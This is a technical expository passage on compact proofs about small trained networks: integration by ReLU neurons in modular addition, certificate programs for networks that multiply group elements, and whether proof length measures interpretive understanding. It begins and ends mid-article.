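Both tables are close to cosine waves. For most neurons in the main model, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variation in the input and one explains more than 98% of the variation in the output weights, and the two frequencies are almost always the same. The model's four main frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59. A neuron with frequency k therefore has uᵢ(a) roughly proportional to cos(ka + φᵢ) and Wᵢ(c) roughly proportional to cos(kc + ψᵢ), where φᵢ and ψᵢ are the phases of the two waves.

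The output phase is about twice the input phase, up to full turns (ψᵢ ≈ 2φᵢ). For frequency 12, a straight line fits this relation with an R² above 0.99. The input phases are spread around the whole circle, with an average gap of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues call this roughly uniform. The standard deviation is close to the mean, as it would be for randomly scattered points, so the phases are far from evenly spaced.

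### From a sum over neurons to an integral

A trigonometric identity separates the two ways in which a neuron's input depends on a and b:

½[cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ)] = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron with frequency k. ReLU of a positive multiple of x is that multiple of ReLU(x), so the size of this factor can move outside the sum. The neurons with frequency k then contribute

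|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU[ ±cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ) ] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ is the neuron's overall strength and the sign is that of cos(k(a − b)/2).

Yip and colleagues read this sum as a quadrature rule, a way of estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its width is wᵢ, suitably scaled, and its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches

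∫ ReLU[ cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) ] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. To see why, substitute θ = φ + k(a + b)/2, which removes the inputs from the ReLU. Write δ for k(a + b − c). The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − δ), which is cos δ · cos 2θ + sin δ · sin 2θ. ReLU(cos θ) is symmetric around zero and sin 2θ is antisymmetric, so the sine term integrates to zero. What remains is cos δ times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

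Shifting φ by half a turn flips the sign inside the ReLU but changes the doubled phase, 2φ, by a full turn, so the result is the same for either sign in the sum. The doubling also makes the integral a wave centered on a + b. If the output phase equaled the input phase, the wave would be centered on half of a + b.

The integral also shows that bounding each neuron separately would give a much looser bound. Each neuron alone can contribute anything between minus and plus its full width, so the separate worst cases add up to 2π, more than nine times the true maximum of ⅔.

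Yip and colleagues call their general approach the infinite-width lens. They treat a layer with many neurons as an approximation to one with infinitely many, and evaluate the resulting integral with pen and paper. For this to work, the neurons must be ordered along a single variable, here the phase. Each neuron's weight must match the interval it covers, and neighboring neurons must behave almost alike on every input. In an earlier workshop version, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) stressed that such neurons do more than indicate whether a feature is present, because together they produce a continuous quantity.

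### Five neurons by hand

In this example, five neurons share one frequency and have phases of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, each with a width of 2π/5, or about 1.257. The inputs satisfy a + b = 0, so the correct answer is c = 0. We look at the logit of that answer, leaving out the factor that depends on a − b.

The neurons at 144° and 216° output zero because their cosines are negative. The neuron at 0° has height 1 × 1 = 1, and the neurons at 72° and 288° each have height 0.309 × (−0.809) = −0.25. The heights add up to 0.5, and multiplying by the width gives 0.628. The integral is 0.667, so the error is 0.038, or 5.8%.

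For any other answer c, the same five neurons give 0.628 · cos(kc), so all the logits shrink by the same factor and keep their order. For other values of a + b, the error in the correct logit varies but never exceeds 11%.

### Bounding the error from slope and spacing

Computing the error in this way requires a separate calculation for each input. A compact proof needs a limit that holds for all inputs at once, and Yip and colleagues get one from the slope of the curve. The derivative of cos u · cos v, where u increases at the same rate as φ and v twice as fast, is

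−sin u · cos v − 2 cos u · sin v

This is never larger than 2 in size, whatever a, b and c are. At a point x inside a rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from its value at φᵢ by at most 2|x − φᵢ|. For a rectangle of width d with φᵢ in the middle, adding up these differences gives at most d²/2. With n equal rectangles of width 2π/n, the total error is at most

n · (2π/n)² / 2 = 2π²/n

For the five neurons above, this bound is 3.95, about a hundred times the actual error and much larger than the integral itself. The bound is useful only with 30 or more neurons, where it drops below ⅔.

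In a trained network, the rectangles have different widths and the phases are not at their midpoints. The program sorts the neurons by phase and lays their rectangles side by side. If a rectangle runs from v to v′ and contains the neuron's phase φ, its error is at most (v′ − φ)² + (v − φ)². If the phase lies outside the rectangle, the bound is the absolute difference between the two squares. The paper prints these two cases the other way round, presumably by mistake, so the reported bounds are sound only if the code has them right. Another term, the sum of wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|, covers the neurons whose output phase ψᵢ is not exactly 2φᵢ.

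Neither formula contains a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons covers every pair of inputs and every answer. Brute force goes through the layer's roughly 131,000 weights once for each of the 3,481 pairs. The program needs to go through them only about once, to read off frequencies and phases, and then does a few operations per neuron. Sorting takes slightly more than linear time, but a proof can include the sorted list, which is quick to check.

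Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2 and apply the bound only to the absolute-value part. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so a relative error would be meaningless for it. They divide the error bound by the average size of the integral, and a result below 1 counts as non-vacuous.

| Frequency (times 2π/59) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
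| Proved limit on relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The proved limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. For frequency 12, the average gap of 0.054 implies about 116 neurons. If they were evenly spaced with equal weights, the spacing error would be at most 2π²/116, or 0.17, compared with an average integral of 0.85. With the real phases and weights, the limit is 0.59. Because the curve repeats after half a turn, Yip and colleagues can overlay the two halves and use narrower rectangles, which lowers the limit to 0.46. The imperfect phase doubling adds another 0.14.

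Much of the bound's remaining looseness comes from ignoring cancellation between errors. The sum overstates the area where neurons crowd together and understates it where they are sparse. Neighboring errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to compute this effect efficiently, and they said they don't completely understand the numerical integration.

The other models follow the same pattern less cleanly. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's input and output frequencies match, ignoring neurons whose largest component is a constant. Yip and colleagues computed bounds only for these 100. These models have 358 combinations of model and frequency, and in 295 of them the sum is within 0.1 of the integral. The median spacing limit for those 295 is 0.40, less than half the 0.85 from predicting zero. These figures support the interpretation for most of the networks, though they exclude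 the third for which no bounds were computed.

### What the bound covers

The bound limits how far one component of the layer's output can be from the integral. This component is the absolute-value part of each neuron's response at its main frequency. The result does not bound the network's accuracy, and it leaves out the x/2 part of ReLU, the weaker frequencies in each neuron, the constant terms, and the contributions that bypass the layer. Yip and colleagues list a bound on the logits "that does not neglect any terms" as future work.

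A theorem about accuracy would also have to show that the correct logit exceeds the 58 others, which a limited error at each frequency doesn't establish by itself. So there is no counterpart here to the 95% accuracy that the cubic proof certifies for Max-of-4. At this size, accuracy is easy to check by brute force, and the main model gets all 3,481 pairs right. The bound adds evidence about how the layer works, because a limit this small couldn't hold for every input unless the neurons approximated this integral.

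### The secondary frequencies

The clock formula fits the network's logits with an R² of 0.98 and the pizza formula with only 0.86, although the pizza formula should fit better if the network runs the pizza algorithm. One of the omitted components explains this mismatch. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part of ReLU, the R² fell to 0.85 for the clock formula and rose to 0.99 for the pizza formula.

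The difference comes from the second-strongest frequency in each neuron's input, which is almost always double the main one. Neurons with frequency 12 also respond weakly at 24. For those with frequency 22, the double is 44, which is equivalent to 15 because a cosine wave at 44 looks the same on whole numbers as one at 59 − 44. The phase of this weaker wave is about 2φᵢ + π. A calculation like the one above shows that it adds a term proportional to

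−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

For pairs on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza logits vanish, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term for the correct answer is positive and near its maximum. When a and b are close together, the extra term is negative, but the pizza logits are strongest there. If the extra term is a quarter as strong as the main one, the logit of the correct answer ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on a − b, instead of from 0 to 1. The logits therefore depend less on a − b, which makes them more like those of a clock.

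Zhong and colleagues had already seen circles with doubled frequencies, which they called "accompanying pizzas". Their formula for these circles matches this one up to a constant. They believed the circles mattered little for the final predictions. Yip and colleagues agree that the network would still work without the correction, but find that it helps with the pairs that the pizza algorithm handles worst.

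### Later work on modular addition

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since independently reproduced the main observations in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and again found one frequency per neuron, doubled output phases and nearly uniform input phases. When they replaced ReLU in the trained network with |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every answer right, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%. This supports Yip and colleagues' decision to concentrate on the absolute-value part.

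He and colleagues also prove that an idealized network of this kind gives the right answer. They assume squaring instead of ReLU, equally many neurons at every frequency, and phases that balance exactly. The logits then have a peak at a + b and, when a and b differ, two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that with ReLU and random, uniformly distributed phases, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. These theorems explain why the design works, but they describe constructed weights, while a compact proof about a trained network has to deal with the uneven phases that training produced.

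The doubling looks like a special case. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies networks in which the two inputs have separate weights, and so separate phases, and finds that the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. When the inputs share weights, as in the network of Yip and colleagues, that sum is twice the common phase.

Researchers now disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a 2026 conference paper, analyzes all the neurons in a representation together and concludes that networks with constant and with trainable attention implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also proposes a common description, based on an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem,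 which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The secondary frequencies move the logits of a pizza network toward the clock formula, which fits the idea that the two types are closer than they first seemed. The error bound doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it refers only to phases and weights.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), however, shows that training one neuron on this task need not lead it to a single frequency. That network is much smaller than the ones above, but even among the 151 models of Yip and colleagues, 24 had at least ten neurons whose input and output frequencies differed.

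## Networks that multiply group elements

Addition modulo 59 is a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, an identity element must leave every other element unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. In many groups, unlike in addition, the order of the two elements affects the result. Wu and colleagues built compact proofs for networks that had learned to combine elements of such groups. They also used the proofs to examine two earlier teams' disagreement about how these networks work.

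### Permutations, cosets and representations

There are six ways to move an equilateral triangle onto itself: leave it alone, rotate it by a third of a turn in either direction, or flip it over one of three axes. These movements give every possible rearrangement of the three corners, and they form a group called S₃. Sₙ is the group of all permutations of n things, so S₄ has 24 elements and S₅ has 120. The product xy means doing y and then x. Swapping corners 1 and 2 and then corners 2 and 3 rotates the triangle one way, and making the swaps in the opposite order rotates it the other way.

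A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the two movements that keep corner 3 in place. It divides the larger group into sets of equal size, called cosets. Here, each coset contains the movements that send corner 3 to the same position. Sorting the movements by which corner they bring to position 3 gives a second family of cosets.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. S₃ has three irreducible representations. One assigns the number 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations, and −1 to the flips. The third assigns each element the 2-by-2 matrix that rotates or flips the plane in the same way. Its counterpart for S₄ is called the standard representation and permutes the corners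 of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. The one for S₅ permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For addition modulo a prime, each frequency in the previous section corresponds to an irreducible representation.

### Matrices or cosets

The network receives two elements x and y and has to output their product. For S₅ there are 120², or 14,400, possible inputs. The network has the single ReLU layer described in the first section, with 128 neurons. Neuron i outputs ReLU[ pᵢ(x) + qᵢ(y) ], and the logit of a candidate answer z is the sum of these outputs weighted by uᵢ(z), plus a bias β(z).

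In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that these networks multiply matrices. In their account, the input tables p and q hold the entries of the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) for some irreducible representation ρ, and the ReLU layer turns them into the product ρ(xy). The output table then scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. For the triangle's 2-by-2 matrices, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for the flips and −1 for the rotations. The trace is always largest at the identity, and xyz⁻¹ is the identity when z = xy. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case of this method.

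Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence from a network trained on S₅. Its input tables could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, the 16 entries of the standard representation's 4-by-4 matrices and the single entry of the sign. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' output that carried the standard representation of xy raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers. They found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups. They did not work out in general how the ReLU layer multiplies two matrices, but they gave a calculation for the one-dimensional case.

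In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons take only a few input values, and that each value corresponds to one coset of some subgroup. In their main example, pᵢ(x) is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the coset of x, and qᵢ(y) takes the same five values depending on the coset of y. They sum to zero exactly when xy belongs to one particular coset, such as the permutations that send 1 to 5.

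When a neuron is active, xy is therefore not in that coset, and the output table lowers the logits of all the coset's members. The neuron is inactive when its input is negative, but a partner with reversed signs covers those cases. The network can use 25 such cosets, one for each way of sending one of five things to one of five places, to rule out every permutation except the right one. By Stander and colleagues' measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆ fit the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly.

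They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They argued that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The drop fits the coset account, since a neuron that responds to both signs no longer has to be paired with another, but the matrix account does not predict it.

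### Vectors that the representation permutes

Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that explains both sets of observations. Up to scale, the three tables of each neuron are

pᵢ(x) = bᵀρ(x)a

qᵢ(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′

uᵢ(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

The vectors b and b′ come from a finite set that ρ permutes, such as the three corners of the triangle. All the neurons in a circuit have the same vector a. Each pair (b, b′) has one neuron, or several whose weights add up to the same total.

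A triangle circuit would have nine neurons. The dot product with the vector a gives each corner a number, and we can choose a so that corners 1, 2 and 3 get 1, 0 and −1. Then pᵢ(x) is the number of the corner that x moves to b, and qᵢ(y) is minus the number of the corner that y moves b′ to. They cancel when y moves b′ to the corner that x then moves to b, which means that xy moves b′ to b, the same coset condition as before.

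The next step is to add up all the pairs. Because ρ only permutes the vectors, the sum can run over c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′ instead of b and b′, and it becomes

f(z | x, y) = −Σ cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ · ReLU[ a·c − a·c′ ]

The inputs x and y no longer appear in the ReLU, only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin on every input. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

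For the triangle, the logit of z is, apart from a constant, minus the total amount by which x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves corners to higher-numbered positions. For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, which moves no corners, so the score is 0. Every other rearrangement moves at least one corner to a higher-numbered position, so every wrong answer scores lower, with two at −1 and three at −2. Wu and colleagues prove that for the standard representation of Sₙ, no wrong answer scores higher than the right one, whatever the vector a.

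They also prove that a table has this form exactly when it is built from a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. Both earlier teams had thus described real properties of individual neurons. What they lacked was an account of how the neurons fit together: the shared vector a, the full set of pairs, and the equal weights. (The sign representation needs only two neurons and the bias β.)

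The new account also explains why the networks learn some representations more often than others. S₅ has two irreducible representations of dimension four, and Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned the standard one much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has 5 members, which requires 25 neurons. The other representation needs a set of 10, which requires 100 neurons. A six-dimensional representation, which none of their 50 networks learned, would need 400 neurons.

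*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives a theoretical explanation for part of this structure. It proves that training drives each neuron to one irreducible representation and aligns the neuron's three tables in the way Wu and colleagues observed. The theorem assumes a squaring activation instead of ReLU and training on every input pair. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, it describes neurons one at a time and does not establish that they form a complete set of pairs.

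### From the interpretation to a bound

The certificate program takes the weights, the group, and a string that assigns each neuron a representation, a set of vectors, and values of a, b and b′. It checks that the representation permutes the vectors, that a is the same throughout each circuit, and that the weights of the pairs are equal. It then builds an idealized network that follows the three formulas above exactly.

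In the idealized network, the correct answer leads the best wrong answer by the same margin, M, on all 14,400 inputs, so the program can calculate M from a single input. Without the symmetry, the program would have to run the idealized network on every input, which would take as long as running the real one.

Next, the program has to bound the distance between the two networks' logits. Comparing all 120 logits on every input would again take as long as brute force. The program uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead, by which a sum of products is never larger than the product of the two lists' lengths. Writing r for the list of neuron outputs on a given input and marking the idealized network with a tilde, this gives

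|f(z) − f̃(z)| ≤ ‖u − ũ‖ · ‖r‖ + ‖ũ‖ · ‖r − r̃‖ + |β − β̃|

The terms with u and β stand for their largest values over all answers z, and the program calculates them once. For each input it then needs only the lengths of r and r − r̃. It adds the exact amount by which the idealized network overstates the logit of the right answer, and calls the total L(x, y). For any wrong answer z,

f(xy) − f(z) ≥ M − L(x, y)

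so the real network is right whenever M is larger than L(x, y). The accuracy bound is the fraction of inputs for which this holds.

A false interpretation can't inflate the result. Whatever the string contains, if the real network gets an input wrong, the left side of the last inequality is zero or negative for some z, so L(x, y) is at least M and the program doesn't count that input. A string that describes a network with an enormous lead would increase M, but it would also move the idealized weights away from the real ones and increase L. Wu and colleagues could therefore run a somewhat unreliable clustering procedure several times to produce the string, and keep the version that gave the best bound, without lengthening the proof.

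Brute force computes 120 logits from 128 neurons on each of 14,400 inputs, which takes about 221 million multiplications. The certificate program's running time grows with the square of the group's size, rather than the cube as for brute force. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds brute force took. At this size, the speedup is far below the factor of 120 between the two growth rates, presumably because of fixed overhead and the extra work for each input. Unlike the cubic proof for Max-of-K, the program still visits every input, but it saves time by not computing every logit for each one. Wu and colleagues also give a looser version of the distance bound that avoids going through all the pairs.

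### Half the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, with an average accuracy of 100% as measured by brute force. The certificate program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The proven bounds were near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the rest.

The researchers inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not match the explanation. In some, the vector a varies from neuron to neuron, so x and y don't disappear from the ReLU. These networks have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training stopped at a worse solution. In others, some of the pairs (b, b′) are missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

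By this inspection, 55 of the 100 networks fit the explanation and 45 deviate from it. (The number of networks with bounds of at least 95% is also 45, by coincidence.) The average bound is 91.7% for the networks that fit and 50.4% for all 100, so the bounds for those that deviate must average almost exactly zero. All 45 bounds of at least 95% therefore belong to networks that fit. The other ten networks that fit have bounds below 95%, which average between 54% and 77%.

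The researchers also trained 100 networks on each of two other groups, S₄ and A₅. A₅ consists of the 60 permutations in S₅ that take an even number of swaps.

| Group | Elements | Neurons | Networks that deviate from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 24 | 64 | 48% |
| S₅ | 120 | 128 | 45% |
| A₅ | 60 | 256 | 78% |

Wu and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for some networks on each group. Missing pairs were much more common on S₄ and A₅ than on S₅, and the researchers observed more of them when the sets of vectors were large compared with the group. In one A₅ network they found the twelve corners of an icosahedron, which make 144 pairs. They gave the A₅ networks more neurons and weaker pressure toward small weights, hoping to get complete sets, but this made little difference.

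The bounds also apply only to accuracy. The researchers adapted the method to bound the loss, which also depends on how far the right answer's score is above the others, but they got no meaningful bound. For groups whose irreducible representations need complex numbers, they have only a conjecture about the circuit.

### Can a bound decide between explanations?

The earlier evidence did little to distinguish the accounts. One example is the resemblance between logits and traces. In the triangle example, the right answer scores 0 and the wrong ones −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2, while the corresponding traces are 2 for the right answer and 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1 for the wrong ones. The traces explain 80% of the variation in the scores, even though the circuit never computes a trace. Under either account, then, one would expect a figure like the 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues measured.

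The interventions of Stander and colleagues have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using cosets. Every intervention changed performance in the same direction as on S₅. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045, probably because only the absolute-value part of ReLU matters in both kinds of network, so the change roughly doubles all the logits.

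Wu and colleagues wrote a certificate program for the coset account to test it in the same way as their own. The program averages each input table over the cosets to get an idealized network, and assumes the worst case for everything the account does not specify. The idealized networks have a positive lead, but the bound on their distance from the real networks is always larger than this lead, and the accuracy bound was 0% in every experiment. The coset account does not include β, which is large in these networks, so the researchers also trained networks without β, but the bounds were still vacuous.

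The coset account requires the triangle's three corners to have different numbers but leaves the values open. If they were 1, 0.99 and −1.99 instead of 1, 0 and −1, the cancellation would still work, but the right answer would lead one of the wrong ones by only 0.01. A proof based on cosets alone has to allow for numbers like these.

This is good evidence that the coset account is incomplete, but a vacuous bound can also come from a poor translation of the account into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong. They also wrote both programs, so a better one for the coset account may exist. The matrix account did not get a comparable test, because they describe no certificate program for it. While the ReLU layer remains a black box, such a program could do little more than run the layer on every input.

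The comparison is more convincing as a check on the new explanation. All the networks Wu and colleagues examined have the two properties the earlier teams described, and nearly all of them give the right answer on every input, so someone studying individual neurons could easily have concluded that one explanation applies to all of them. The failed bounds led the researchers to the networks with varying vectors and missing pairs, which they still can't fully explain.

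The dispute between the first two teams seems to have been friendly. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. Later researchers have built on the matrix account. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends it to multiplication modulo numbers without repeated prime factors, where some elements have no inverse. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) lists that account among the most direct influences on its study of an infinite group.

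## Does a shorter proof show better understanding?

Wu and colleagues used proved bounds to compare explanations of one kind of network, but the original project sought a more general measure. In a February 2024 seminar talk, Gross proposed treating the level of mechanistic detail in an explanation as inversely proportional to the length of a formal proof, with the proved bound held fixed. Existing tests measured only faithfulness, and the explanation "I ran the network on every input" is perfectly faithful. Gross told Filan that causal scrubbing has the same problem, because it gives a perfect score to the whole network offered as its own explanation. Counting the parts of an explanation doesn't help either, since one part could be running the entire network.

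Gross and colleagues tested the idea on their Max-of-K networks. They concluded that proofs based on more understanding are shorter, and that among proofs of the same length, those based on more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds.

### Where the 102 strategies come from

The 102 strategies are the brute-force proof, the cubic proof, and 100 versions of a single subcubic program. The versions differ in three settings: ten ways to bound the part of the attention scores that the leading piece leaves out, five ways to handle the direct path, and whether to use the mean+diff trick when combining them (10 × 5 × 2 = 100).

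Running all of them on 151 networks gives 15,402 results, but these are far from independent. Two strategies that differ in one setting share the rest of their code. One of the five options for the direct path takes the largest difference anywhere in the table instead of the largest in each row. Gross and colleagues included it only for comparison, and the 20 of the 100 strategies that use it never give a tighter bound than their row-by-row counterparts. The networks are also very similar, since they differ only in their random seeds. Any pattern that involves long proofs is based on just two strategies.

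### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting what it leaves unexplained. They divide the computation into white boxes, whose structure the proof exploits, and black boxes, whose values it has to look up one by one. A black box that takes one of n possible inputs and returns k real numbers has n × k free parameters, so one with 64 possible inputs and two outputs has 128. A proof's unexplained dimensionality is the total number of free parameters in its black boxes.

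The direct path is a table with a row for each of the 64 query tokens and a column for each of the 64 answers. A proof that looks up every entry leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 (2¹²) dimensions unexplained. If the direct path ignored the query token, all rows would be the same, and 64 numbers would be enough to describe the table.

The same rule gives the figures for whole proofs. Brute force treats the network as one black box that maps each of 64⁴ sequences to 64 logits, which gives 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions, about a billion. The cubic proof uses three 64 by 64 lookup tables and two 64 by 4 tables for the positions. Together they have 12,800 entries, and the closest power of two is 2¹⁴.

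| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ |
| Subcubic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank QK | 2¹² | 2²² |
| Quadratic QK | 2¹² | 2²¹ |

Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive. But nearly all of the drop happens between brute force and the cubic proof, a step that accounts for 16 of the 18 halvings in unexplained dimensions and 22 of the 26 halvings in FLOPs. There is hardly any trend among the subcubic proofs. The low-rank QK proof leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the plain subcubic proof but takes slightly more computation.

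The big step also requires the least knowledge of the trained network. Gross told Filan that it takes only one insight: the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof doesn't need the fact that this token is the maximum. The convexity theorem behind it holds for all weights, so most of the saving comes from knowing how attention heads work in general. The trained weights affect the bound, which would be much lower than 95% if the weights didn't fit the assumptions.

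### Two measurements of one program

The correlation between unexplained dimensionality and FLOPs also comes partly from how the two are defined. Unexplained dimensionality is the number of entries a certificate program has to go through, and the FLOP count is the number of operations it performs on them. A program with larger tables will therefore usually take longer, however well its author understands the network.

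The count also depends on what one treats as a black box. The embeddings, the four matrices in the attention head and the output matrix contain 8,320 weights. Anyone who knows the architecture can therefore specify the network's behavior completely with 8,320 numbers, without knowing how it finds the maximum. Brute force's count is a billion only because the definition ignores the architecture that the program runs. The cubic proof's count of 12,800 also exceeds the number of weights, because the proof treats every table entry as independent, although each table is a product of matrices that pass through a layer 32 values wide.

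A measure of understanding would have to be independent of the proof. For instance, researchers who had studied a network could predict the effects of changing particular weights, and one could test whether those with shorter proofs predict more accurately.

### Faithfulness at a fixed length

The test of faithfulness is better designed because it compares different networks under the same certificate program. The interpretation treats the attention table as a rank-one matrix, and the ratio of the table's first singular value to its second measures how accurate that approximation is. Across the 151 networks, the ratio averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

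Gross and colleagues plotted this ratio against tightness for the subcubic strategies that rely on the one-piece approximation. In each class of proof, networks with higher ratios tend to get tighter bounds. The trend is clearest for the strategy that uses singular values to limit the remainder:

tightness ≈ 0.44 + 0.00020 · (σ₁/σ₂)

The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks (R² = 0.41). The slope is shallow, with tightness about 0.026 higher for each standard deviation increase in the ratio. The trend is also positive in the other settings, with an R² of 0.37 for five numbers, 0.23 for ten, 0.22 for twenty, and 0.42 for ten numbers with 128 possible tokens.

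However, the upward slope in the clearest case was close to guaranteed. Once the program removes the leading piece, the largest singular value of the remainder is σ₂, the second singular value of the original table. This strategy's allowance for error is proportional to σ₂, so a smaller σ₂ means a smaller allowance and, other things being equal, a tighter bound. The unexplained variation, over half of the total, is more informative. It presumably comes from the copying table and the direct path, which the ratio doesn't describe. The other strategies calculate their allowances differently, so their weaker trends are better evidence that faithfulness itself matters.

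### More understanding, looser bounds

Across all the strategies, however, proofs that explain more seem to give weaker bounds. Brute force leaves the most unexplained but gives the exact accuracy, while the cubic and subcubic proofs explain more but certify a lower accuracy. In slides for NeurIPS 2024, Gross and colleagues presented as a puzzle why more structure doesn't always give a better bound.

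The paper describes this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. This happens because using an interpretation to shorten a proof is a form of lossy compression, like compressing a photograph. At any given file size, better compression software gives a sharper picture. But small files are blurrier than large ones, and only good software can make small files that are usable. In a mixed collection, the pictures made with good software could therefore be blurrier on average.

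The proofs fit this explanation. The subcubic proof certifies 70% accuracy with 2²¹ FLOPs. With the same compute, brute force would check less than a millionth of the inputs and prove an accuracy close to zero. Using the interpretation improves the bound at a fixed proof length, but shortening the proof still weakens the bound. This loss would disappear only if the weights matched the interpretation exactly, as they do in the idealized group networks.

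Simpson's paradox describes this pattern only loosely, because "understanding" refers to two different quantities. Within a class of proofs, it means how well the interpretation fits a particular network, and across classes it means how much of the computation the proof takes from the interpretation. A proof can rely heavily on an interpretation that fits badly, so a fair assessment of understanding should compare proofs of similar length or tightness.

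### Better mathematics, same understanding

Even at the same length, a tighter bound need not reflect more insight into the network. The max row-diff trick more than doubles the low-rank QK bound, but it is an inequality about products of any matrices and reveals nothing new about how these networks find the maximum. Two researchers with identical interpretations could get very different grades because one of them knows more linear algebra. (The mean+diff trick is different in this respect, because it exploits a fact about the trained weights.)

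Gross also argued in the talk that failure to shorten a proof shows a lack of understanding. He told Filan that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning that it can't be done without understanding. Whenever he got stuck on shortening a proof, he said, he realized that there was something about the network he had not understood. His example was the unexplained cancellation between rectangles in modular addition. This is a good reason to use such failures as a guide to where more research is needed. But someone can also fail to shorten a proof because they lack a mathematical tool, or because that part of the network has no short explanation.

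Proof length also depends on what counts as a proof. The talk allowed any formal system, whereas the paper by Gross and colleagues requires checking time to be proportional to length. This rules out dependently typed systems such as Martin-Löf type theory, in which a short proof can take a long computation to check. For those systems, the researchers would instead measure the length of the record of the check. Standard set theory and the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL meet the requirement as they are.

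In practice, the choice of logic probably matters less than how efficiently someone writes the certificate program. By the rough count given earlier, a brute-force program that stored its tables would need about 2³³ FLOPs instead of 2⁴⁷. That saving is about 14 of the 22 halvings between the brute-force and cubic proofs, and it requires no interpretation of the weights.

Another complication is that a large part of a proof's length has little to do with the network's particular algorithm. When Filan asked how much of a proof deals with error terms rather than the core explanation, Gross answered that essentially all of it does. In the group proofs, nearly all the work goes into showing that the real network is close enough to the idealized one. All three projects used the same matrix inequalities.

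Proof length can measure understanding only up to a point. Brute force requires computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of inputs. Gross aims for a proof that requires computation proportional only to their sum, because it goes through the weights once and the data once. He thinks the proof for the ReLU layer in modular addition roughly achieves this. There may still be more to understand about the algorithm at that point, but a better explanation would barely shorten the proof, because most of the computation goes into comparing the explanation with the weights.

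### Short proofs without human insight

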